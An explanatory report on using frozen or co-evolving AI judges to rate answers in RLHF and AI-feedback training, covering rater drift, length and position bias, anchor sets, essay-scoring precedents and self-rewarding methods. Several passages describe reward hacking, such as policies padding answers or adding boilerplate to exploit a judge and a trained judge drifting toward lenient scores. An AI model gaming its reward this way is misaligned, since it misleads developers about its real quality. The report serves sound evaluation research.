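# Frozen AI judges as raters: what they fix about drift and what biases they bring

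## How ratings train a model, and what drift and bias mean

Developers train chat assistants partly on ratings. A language model answers a request, a rater scores the answer or compares it with another, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better-rated kinds of answers more likely. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the rater is a second language model, the training signal is called AI feedback. A frozen AI judge is a language model that rates answers and whose weights and settings stay the same while the assistant is trained.

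People who rate for weeks may change their standards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) names changed expectations among crowdworkers as one possible reason why some scores differed from earlier ones. A model with fixed weights does not tire or become stricter after a month of good answers. But it makes errors of its own, and training can exploit them, so it matters which of those errors do damage.

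In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained, whose answers the rater evaluates. A *judge* is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two.

### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the form of the loop that later work on AI feedback adopted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

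Nobody can rank every answer a policy writes during training, so the researchers trained a stand-in. This is the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Its training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the contractor preferred, y_l the other answer, r the reward model's number, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time; if they are equal, 50%. Only the difference enters the formula. Add 10 to every reward and nothing changes, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand.

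The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that score higher than expected more probable. A penalty for moving far from the starting model keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The cycle can then repeat, with the improved policy writing new answers, raters comparing them, and a new reward model replacing the old one. Bai, Jones and colleagues ran this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks.

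Drift is a problem because the rating is repeated. Raters in week five see better answers than raters in week one did, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a given answer would still get the same rating.

### Two early forms of AI feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing one probability in the training loop, that a human prefers answer 1 to answer 2, with the probability that an AI judge does. It then raises the questions of how well the judge's preferences match human judgment and how their bias affects later learning.

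Two methods established the substitution. Both are history by now, with models several generations old, but they show the mechanics plainly.

The earlier one comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then prompted the model to criticise its own answer under one of 16 principles, and next to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. They did this four times for each initial prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

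At the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, the judge, received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the answers marked (A) and (B). The researchers used the probability it gave to each letter instead of a written verdict, and rescaled the two to sum to one, so a label might be 0.7 against 0.3. About 183,000 of these comparisons, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. People therefore still decided which answers were more helpful, but they influenced the harm labels only through the wording of the principles.

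Crowdworkers found the result less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. But training for too long led to *reward hacking*, where the policy's score rose but its replies did not improve by the true standard. It responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared ordinary RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces all the human labels with an AI judge's. Their judge, the largest PaLM 2 model, read instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then took the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges show *position bias*, a preference for an answer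 based on its place in the prompt. They trained a reward model on the averaged labels, and the rest of the loop ran as usual.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. The difference was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that substituting AI feedback for human feedback worked on that task. It tells us little about drift, because the reward models learned from fixed sets of labels and nobody had to keep a standard steady over months.

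Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. The score is then rescaled to between −1 and 1. They wanted to avoid the reward model becoming outdated, because it learns from the initial policy's answers and the policy's answers become less like those as training goes on. With the same small judge, direct scoring beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the judge's preferences were first used to train a reward model.

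The direct route is central to this subject because the policy trains on the judge's scores with nothing in between, so it learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Judges are now used for much more than preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its main title with the statistical review, also describes their use in evaluation and in rubric-based rewards. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers no program can verify.

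### What a frozen judge holds fixed

A *frozen judge* is a judge whose weights, prompt, rubric and decoding settings all stay fixed. To fix the weights, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, pinned each openly available judge by its revision hash, a code that identifies one exact set of files. A product name is not enough to identify the weights because the model behind it can change, as Lee and colleagues warned about the PaLM 2 models served through Google Cloud. Zhang and Yang do not count even a dated snapshot of a commercial model as frozen, because the user cannot check the weights.

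The prompt includes the rubric, any worked examples, and the rule for ordering the candidates. Decoding settings govern how the model picks its words. Zhang and Yang fixed the temperature (how much randomness the model allows) at 0.6, a related cut-off called top-p at 0.95, and the random seed of every call. The step that turns the judge's output into a number is also part of the setup. When the judge in Constitutional AI reasoned before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which changed the training signal without changing the judge's weights or prompt.

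A frozen judge that samples its words at random can still give the same answer a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. This variation is noise, and it averages out over many ratings. *Bias* is systematic error, which repeating the rating does not remove. *Drift* is a change over time in the average score a rater would give the same answer. A completely frozen judge cannot drift, but it keeps any bias it had.

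### Origin, order and resolution

"The rater has changed" can mean several things, and Zhang and Yang offer a compact model for telling them apart. They built it for successive versions of a judge, but it fits a human rater on two dates just as well:

s(x) = g( w·z(x) + b )

Here x is the answer and s(x) is its score. z(x) lists the qualities the rater sees in the answer, such as accuracy and clarity. The weights w set how much each quality counts, b is an offset added to the total for every answer, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score on the scale.

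If only b changes, the *origin* has shifted. All answers move up or down together on the underlying scale and keep their ranking, so converting old scores to new ones corrects the shift.

If the relative weights in w change, the order of the answers can change. Suppose one answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and another scores 6 and 8. A rater who weights accuracy at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3 gives them 7.1 and 6.6. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores become 6.2 and 7.2, so the second answer now ranks higher. No conversion of old scores can fix this, because two answers that used to tie may now get different scores. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, unless the new weights are a multiple of the old ones, a sufficiently varied set of answers will contain pairs that swap places.

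New instructions can cause the same change in human raters. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Earlier workers had not been told this. The researchers suspect that this is why two older types of model scored much closer together on harmlessness than they had before.

Finally, g can go flat, which lowers *resolution*, or how finely the scores separate answers of different quality. A rater who gives nearly every answer a 7 may still notice every flaw, but the scores no longer show which answers are better, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

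Most talk of drift in human raters concerns the origin. Research on examinations has a name for it. *Severity* is how low a rater scores on average, for answers of given quality, and Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, models how it moves over hours or days of marking. In the standard model he builds on, the log odds that a rater gives a score of k and not k − 1 are

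1.7 × (θ − β − d_k)

where θ is the ability of the person under examination, β the rater's severity at that time, and d_k the difficulty of the step up to k. Severity stands right next to ability with a minus sign. If both rise by the same amount, the odds of every score stay as they were, and someone who sees only the scores will conclude that nothing has happened.

### An offset that cancels and a bias that does not

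Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers rises by 0.5 between two checkpoints (saved stages of training), from 6.0 to 6.5. Over the same period, the human raters become harsher by 0.5, so their average score stays at 6.0 and doesn't show the gain. A frozen judge that always scores 0.8 too high would give 6.8 and then 7.3, which shows the correct gain of 0.5 even though both scores are too high.

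Now give the judge a different flaw on top. It adds 0.1 for every 100 extra words, and the later checkpoint writes 300 words more per answer. The judge now reports a gain of 0.8, of which 0.3 is length. (That this equals the offset is a coincidence.)

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Human raters, severity up by 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
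| Frozen judge, constant offset | 6.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Frozen judge, offset and length bias | 6.8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The reward-model formula uses differences, so a constant offset cancels out. A bias tied to something the policy can change, such as length, does not cancel, and it gives the policy a second way to earn reward. Adding 500 words raises the reward as much as the whole real improvement did. This can happen even if the judge never changes.

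The offset doesn't cancel when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. A rule that keeps only answers scoring 7 or more would admit the later checkpoint's average answer, whose true quality is 6.5. Cancellation also fails near the top of the scale, where answers worth 9.3 and 9.8 would both score 10. Finally, the offset must be the same for every model, but *self-preference*, a judge's favour for its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, raises only some models' scores.

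The human raters' problem is easier to solve than it looks in the table. If they had rescored the earlier answers at the later date, they would have given them 5.5, revealing the change in severity. Raters can detect such changes with an *anchor set*, which is a fixed set of answers with fixed human labels that they rescore later. Comparing old and new answers side by side also avoids the problem, because a change in severity affects both equally.

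Human raters also seem to favor longer text. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 164 characters after training on AI feedback and 161 after training on human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. When the researchers statistically corrected for length, the AI-feedback policy's win rate with human judges fell from 71% to 59%. The correction is rough, as they acknowledge, but a drop of that size suggests that a good part of the apparent gain came with the longer text.

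Some researchers and developers address these problems by holding the judge fixed throughout training, so that any change in the average score must come from the policy's answers. Others use a *co-evolving judge*, whose weights or rubric change along with the policy, so that it can keep telling answers apart as they improve and close the loopholes the policy finds. Still others keep human labels as the reference and use a fixed judge to extend them to far more answers than people could rate.

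## The case for a judge that never changes

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint of a policy every week for six months. The developer can use scores to tell whether the June version is better than the January version only if a score of 7 means the same thing in both months. Scores used directly as training rewards must also keep the same meaning, or the same answer may get a high reward in January and a low one in June. Human raters' standards may shift over that time. A frozen judge's standards don't, so apart from sampling noise, any change in the average score must come from the answers.

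A frozen judge can be better for comparing two checkpoints even if a careful panel of people would rate any single answer more accurately. The judge's error cancels out of the comparison if it is constant, but when two careful panels rate the checkpoints six months apart, any difference in their standards affects the result.

Drift is a weaker argument for a frozen judge when raters compare answers than when they score them, because extra severity applies to both answers in a pair and cancels out. Drift damages preference labels only if it changes what raters value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) model that possibility in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Standard RLHF assumes that each pair of answers has one fixed probability that a person prefers the first, and it treats disagreement as noise around that number. In their model, the probability depends on the rater's state,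 such as mood or attention, so the reward model learns an average over the states the raters were in.

Suppose rested raters prefer the more careful of two answers 70% of the time and strained raters 55% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the reward model learns a preference of 62.5%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.51 instead of the 0.85 that rested raters alone would have produced. When such states come and go at random around a stable preference, their effect fades as the number of labels grows. But during a long run of strained weeks, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted preference.

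This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured the effect. It is hard to test with preference data sets because, although they often include timestamps, they don't reliably identify the rater and rarely record how long the person had been working or what they had read beforehand. The best measurements of human drift therefore come from other kinds of rating.

### Drift in classrooms and examinations

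Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied two years of ratings of 458 middle school teachers, whose lessons were scored on a standard protocol for secondary classrooms. They faced the same problem as a developer with a series of checkpoints, since when scores change, either the teaching or the raters may have changed. They found that raters drifted most in their first days of observation, so discarding the scores from those days would remove the steepest part of the drift. But even after nearly two years of scoring, the raters had not reached a common level of severity.

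The effect of rater drift on an average score depends on whether raters drift together. In Uto's model of examination marking, a rater's severity in each session varies around its value in the previous session, with a spread that differs between raters. Steady raters have a spread near zero, and earlier studies he cites found both steady raters and raters whose severity changed gradually. Because these changes accumulate, the severity of a rater with a spread of 0.1 per session will typically have moved by about 0.5 after 25 sessions (0.1 × √25), on a scale where the model sets the standard deviation of raters' starting severities to 1.

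If 40 raters drift like this independently, their average moves by only about 0.08, because most of the individual movements cancel. But if they all drift in the same direction, perhaps because they all see the same policy improve, adding more raters doesn't reduce the drift. This shared drift is the main argument for a frozen judge, and it is the hardest kind to detect because the raters still agree with one another.

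Some rating programmes keep drift very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a study published in 2019, in which essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' scaled scores by less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in that conclusion, but even a change several times larger would be minor. However, opposite drifts can offset each other in a total, so a steady total doesn't prove that raters still reward the same things.

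*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on practitioners who learned to rate how well children function at home, at school and in other settings. At certification, the total scores of 315 practitioners had an average correlation of 0.990 with the criterion ratings. The average was 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three years, when 193 practitioners had valid data. These correlations are very high, but they don't depend on the overall level of the scores. If every practitioner had started to add five points to every case, the correlations would have stayed the same. The result is therefore good evidence that trained people can keep cases in the same order for three years, but it doesn't show whether they became harsher or more lenient.

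### One idea, rated twice by 63 researchers

In a more direct test, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked people to rate the same item twice without telling them they would see it again.

In each of two waves, 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University read seven research ideas in shuffled order. A language model had written six of them. The seventh, a control that appeared in both waves, summarised another researcher's published paper from the participant's field. All the ideas had the same format. Participants scored each one on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The median gap between the waves was 23 days.

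The overall score for the control had a reliability of 0.59, measured as an intraclass correlation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. Roughly, 59% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between the participants and the ideas they rated, and the rest changed from one occasion to the next. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single participant's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the 11-point scale before one could confidently call it a real change of view.

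Most of this is noise, though, rather than drift. The control's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the interval, −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. The researchers tried several rules for excluding outliers and got rises between 0.31 and 0.48. Whether the rise was statistically significant depended on the rule, so it isn't established. The researchers also found no effect of the number of days between the waves, although 63 people may be too few to show one.

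A smaller group of 24 other participants gave a similar result. They rated the same seven ideas in both waves, for a total of 168 repeated ratings, and their scores rose by an average of 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues use this result to argue that familiarity with the questionnaire doesn't raise scores by itself. It is also a second measurement of drift, with more repeated items per person, and is closer to zero than the larger group's. Unlike the larger group, these 24 saw no new ideas in the second wave, so if raters change their standards because they keep seeing new machine-written ideas, this group would not have shown it.

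The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave each of the eight qualities in their overall scores, and tested whether those weights changed between the waves. They found no significant change, but the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.071, so they could have missed a modest shift. This suggests that any change was in the offset rather than the weights.

This counts against the frozen-judge view, because a developer can correct an offset with an anchor set. If human drift is mostly an offset, the developer can remove it without replacing the human raters.

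### A gain that may have been drift

The second half of the study is closer to using a frozen judge, because the researchers fitted an automatic evaluator to human ratings and then held it fixed. GPT-4o wrote 100 ideas for each participant. A language model scored these on the same eight qualities, and the researchers combined the scores using weights they had set by hand. The six highest-ranked ideas went into the first wave.

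After that wave, they used the ratings of 41 faculty members to adjust the evaluator. They first rescaled its score on each quality to match the human scores, then estimated new weights for combining the rescaled scores. On ideas held back from the fitting, the prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for an evaluator that weighted all the qualities equally. The adjusted evaluator then selected six ideas per participant for the second wave from the same pools, which had not changed. On average, participants had already seen 2.78 of their six ideas.

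Participants scored the machine-written ideas in the second wave 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but they also scored the unchanged control idea 0.44 points higher. Without the control, the 0.29-point rise would have looked like a small success for the adjusted evaluator. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from that person's change on the other ideas, the average change became −0.16. When they left out the ideas that appeared in both waves, the same correction reduced an apparent gain of 0.57 to 0.12, which was far from significant.

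Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains were transient, but their data are also consistent with other conclusions. The interval around −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the original 0.29. The adjusted evaluator may have made things worse by three quarters of a point, done nothing, or produced a real gain larger than the raw scores showed. Much of this uncertainty comes from the correction, which relies on one repeated idea per person. The average change on that idea is uncertain by almost 0.6 points in either direction.

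Even so, the design shows why people worry about drift. If a team collects human ratings before and after changing its system but repeats no items, it can't tell whether the output got better or the raters got more generous. Here the possible shift in the raters was larger than the apparent improvement.

A frozen judge may not be the answer, though. The adjusted evaluator was itself frozen, as a record of what a group of people thought in the first wave. If those people later changed their minds for good reasons, such as learning more about their field, the evaluator would keep choosing ideas by the old standard. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat some items in every round and build systems that adapt to changing standards. They would keep a set of ideas fixed as the reference and let the rater change.

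### The precedent in essay scoring

When a testing organisation uses an essay question on two dates, its raters may apply a different standard the second time. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe the usual check, called trend scoring. Raters on the second date rescore a sample of papers from the first date, and the organisation compares the two sets of scores. If the standard has moved, the organisation may have to treat the question as two different questions or drop it from the second test.

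An anchor set works in the same way, and developers who use one can make a mistake that Donoghue and Sgammato illustrate with an extreme example. In it, a question has only two possible scores, 1 and 2, and raters on the second date give half the papers a 1 and half a 2, regardless of the papers' earlier scores. The apparent drift then depends entirely on which papers the organisation chose to rescore.

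| Papers chosen for rescoring | Average on first date | Average on second date | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scored 1, 50 scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 scored 1, 90 scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 harsher |
| 80 scored 1, 20 scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 more lenient |

The raters behave identically in all three rows. A milder form of the same error appears whenever ratings contain noise, because top scores are partly due to luck. Suppose a policy's answers average 6 and a developer builds an anchor set from answers that once received a 9. With a reliability of 0.59, the same raters would give those answers about 7.8 the second time (6 + 0.59 × 3). The drop would look like a sharp rise in severity even though no rater's standard had changed.

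Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to take papers that received the same first score and compare the scores second raters gave them on the first date with the scores raters gave them on the later date. Luck then affects both sets of scores equally. To use this method, a developer needs at least two people to rate every anchor answer at the start.

Measuring drift more accurately also makes it possible to correct for it. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes the idea as simple. Different raters rescore a representative sample at another administration of the test, and the organisation adjusts scores by the drift it finds. Organisations can also limit drift before it happens. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studies calibration, a quality control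 on how raters apply the scoring criteria. The GRE is an admissions test for graduate schools, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS).

ETS also has something much like a frozen judge. Its e-rater program measures features of an essay and adds them up with fixed weights to predict the score a person would give. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) examined whether e-rater could help keep the scale of the GRE writing test stable. The paper found that e-rater agreed with human raters about as well as in earlier research, and concluded that tracking the gap between human and e-rater scores over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent.

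The program's role here is limited. In *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2014), Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues describe a check-score model, in which ETS compares the e-rater score with the assigned one. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (2014), Wang and von Davier propose methods for monitoring automated and human scoring, and note that much about the performance of automated systems was still unknown. The precedent therefore supports using a fixed program to monitor human raters more than it supports removing them.

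This caution is needed because the same gap between human and e-rater scores can have two explanations. Suppose that in January human raters give essays an average of 4.0 and e-rater gives them 4.1. In June the human average is 3.8, and e-rater still gives 4.1. The raters may have become harsher by 0.2. Or the June essays may be less well argued but similar in vocabulary, length and grammar, and the raters have correctly noticed a decline that e-rater doesn't measure.

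A change in the mix of essays can also create a gap between human and e-rater scores, even if standards and average quality stay the same. Human raters seem to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features, so the two will disagree more on some kinds of essay than on others.

Trend scoring can show whether the raters or the essays have changed. If raters rescore the January essays in June and give them 3.8 instead of 4.0, the raters have become stricter, but if they give them 4.0 again, the essays have changed. The fixed program detects a change at little cost, and people then have to find the cause. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) point out in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that a badly chosen sample misleads in the same way when one of the two raters is a scoring engine.

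The analogy with essay scoring is limited because a policy in training adjusts to its judge's scores over thousands of outputs, which GRE test takers don't do with e-rater. When a gap opens between a frozen judge and human raters during training, the likelier explanation is that the policy has learned to produce what the judge scores highly. A developer should rule that out before concluding that the human raters have drifted.

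### Scores that anyone can run again

A frozen judge also makes it easier to rescore old answers, which is useful even if human raters drift very little. Suppose a developer discovers in June that the rubric has been rewarding boilerplate. The developer can correct the rubric and rescore the saved answers from every checkpoint since January, which puts the whole history on one new scale. To do the same with people, the developer would have to pay for six months of ratings again, and the raters might drift while they worked.

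Being able to rerun the judge also makes it easier to audit. An outsider with the weights, prompt and settings can check a reported score. The outsider can also delete one sentence from an answer, or double its length, and see how the score changes. This is difficult with human raters because they remember what they have already read. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some participants recognised the control idea and rated it differently as a result. A judge that starts each call afresh has no memory of the last one. All of this assumes that the developer still has the same model, which a hosted product doesn't guarantee.

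The other familiar argument for a frozen judge is cost. The large saving comes from using a judge to score the answers that the policy writes throughout training, rather than from avoiding checks for drift in human ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With ratings that noisy, a developer would need about 470 independent repeated ratings to estimate a shift in the average to within 0.2 points, or about 1,900 to estimate it to within 0.1. (Chat answers may be easier to rate consistently than research ideas, which would lower both numbers.) A few hundred extra ratings would cost little next to the roughly 135,000 human comparisons in Constitutional AI.

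Developers still use human raters despite this saving. In 2022, AI feedback made up about 58% of the comparisons in Constitutional AI, but that figure is too old to show current practice. In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still described RLHF labels as the work of paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors. They don't say how many labels now come from AI judges, and they decline to infer how any particular deployed model was trained.

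## The case for a judge that changes with the model it trains

A frozen judge keeps a fixed standard, and a standard that is hard for a weak policy to meet may be easy for a strong one. Once most of a policy's answers get 5 out of 5, the scores don't distinguish between those answers, even if some are still clearly better than others. Researchers who favour a co-evolving judge conclude that the standard has to rise as the policy improves.

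Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, put this in terms of probabilities. A policy's average reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all answers y, where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y and r(y) is the judge's score. Moving a small probability ε from answer B to answer A therefore changes the average reward by

ε × ( r(A) − r(B) )

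If two answers score 8 and 4, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the worse one to the better one raises the expected score by 0.4. If they score 7.1 and 7.0, the same move raises it by only 0.01, so the training signal is weak.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, can also make a small gap between scores misleading. It samples several answers to one question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. After this, a pair of answers scored 7.1 and 7.0 is as far apart as a pair scored 8 and 4. If the gap of 0.1 comes from noise or from a bias in the judge, the policy still learns from it as strongly as from the larger gap.

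Another argument is that a frozen judge may not keep up with the model it trains. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. Human preferences limit what a reward model can learn, and a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy trains. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubric* that static rubrics can miss the new strengths and mistakes of an improving policy. An earlier version of the abstract made the stronger claim that static rubrics written by people "inevitably cause policy lag".

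These arguments lead to different remedies. A better rubric is enough if the judge can detect the error when asked to look for it. Otherwise, the judge has to become more capable.

### One model that answers and judges

Yuan and colleagues gave both jobs to one model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of training then had five steps:

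1. A fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, unless they tied.
5. The model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

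The improved model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

| | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved even though the researchers gave it no further examples of judging. They suggest that judging is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But two rounds of self-training added only three points of agreement, after the examples based on human rankings had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the higher win rate. The model gained little in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding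 Language Models* (2025) later described this as a general weakness of self-rewarding methods, and had the model judge each step of a solution instead.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, went further by training the model to judge as well as to answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most. The model then acted as a *meta-judge*, comparing pairs of its own judgements of that answer and choosing the more accurate one. It trained on the best and worst judgements as a pair, alongside the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring one as the loser.

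Over four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the judge training it reached 35.5%, so judge training accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is less clear. It agreed with GPT-4's rankings on 56.0% of 170 pairs of answers at the start and 57.4% at the end, a difference of two or three pairs. In another test, the judge ranked seven answers and GPT-4 checked its top and bottom choices. Agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the model without judge training ended at 64.4%.

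The judge also became more lenient. Its average score for answers by the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The meta-judge caused much of this. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so the judge learned to give higher scores. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge went from choosing the first one 48% of the time to 88%. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

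That is a larger drift than Zhang, Wang and Chen found in people. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but training a judge can clearly cause drift, which a frozen judge avoids.

### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a different safeguard, used in a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. The model also acts as its own critic. It first learns to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and people write others for particular kinds of request.

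The model also works on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. The developers use these attempts to keep updating the critic. They expect what it learns there to improve its judgement of creative writing or advice, where no program can check the answer. They say its standards change "in lockstep with the policy's evolution".

The safeguard is sensible because the correct answer to a checkable problem doesn't come from the model. But the developers report no experiment that isolates its effect. They compare the finished model with other companies' models, but not with a version of K2 whose critic stayed fixed. K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, against 72.8% for the next best model in the table, but many parts of its training could explain that. It is still unclear whether training a critic on checkable problems,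 such as sums, helps it judge subjective qualities, such as the tact of a letter.

### Fixed weights and a changing rubric

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the judge's weights and trains a model to write the judge's rubrics. This is still a co-evolving judge because the rubrics change.

The policy is Qwen3-8B, which also writes the rubrics under a different prompt. The judge is the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps each. In the policy phase, for each question, Qwen3-8B writes a rubric and eight answers. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 by that rubric, and the policy learns from the scores.

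In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for a question, and the judge uses each one to score two answers. One comes from the current policy, and the other from a version 20 to 100 steps older, which the researchers saved in a replay buffer. They treat the newer answer as the better one. A rubric earns

0.7 × ( score of newer answer − score of older answer ) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the rubric has a structure the judge can read and 0 if it doesn't. A readable rubric that leads the judge to score the answers 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51. One that leads to 0.8 for both earns 0.3.

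Training makes the rubrics easier for the judge to apply. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", which a judge can apply only if it can do the mathematics. The trained model put 80% of the weight on one criterion that states the answer, 144, which a very small judge can look for.

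The main results are average scores on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and chat. A separate conference abstract, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, gives somewhat different figures for the same project.

| Source of the rubrics | Conference abstract | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Model trained first, then held fixed | 68.4–68.7 | 68.0–68.3 |
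| Model trained along with the policy | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| The same, with a 0.6B judge | 70.0 | 67.9 |

The difference between 69.5 and 69.3 probably comes from the reward. The abstract describes a simpler reward, which is 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The full paper tests that reward as a variant and also gets 69.5. The change in reward may also explain the results for the 0.6B judge, but neither version reports a run that would confirm this. The abstract supports the claim that a tiny judge does as well as a larger one, but in the full paper it scores 1.4 points lower.

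Most of the average advantage over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the policy scored 86.2 with co-evolving rubrics and 58.7 with GPT-4.1's. Without that benchmark, the averages are 67.7 and 67.4. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the 12 benchmarks that tests open-ended chat, co-evolving rubrics did worse (42.2) than rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5) or the untrained Qwen3-8B (45.9). Developers most need a judge for open-ended answers, because no program can check them.

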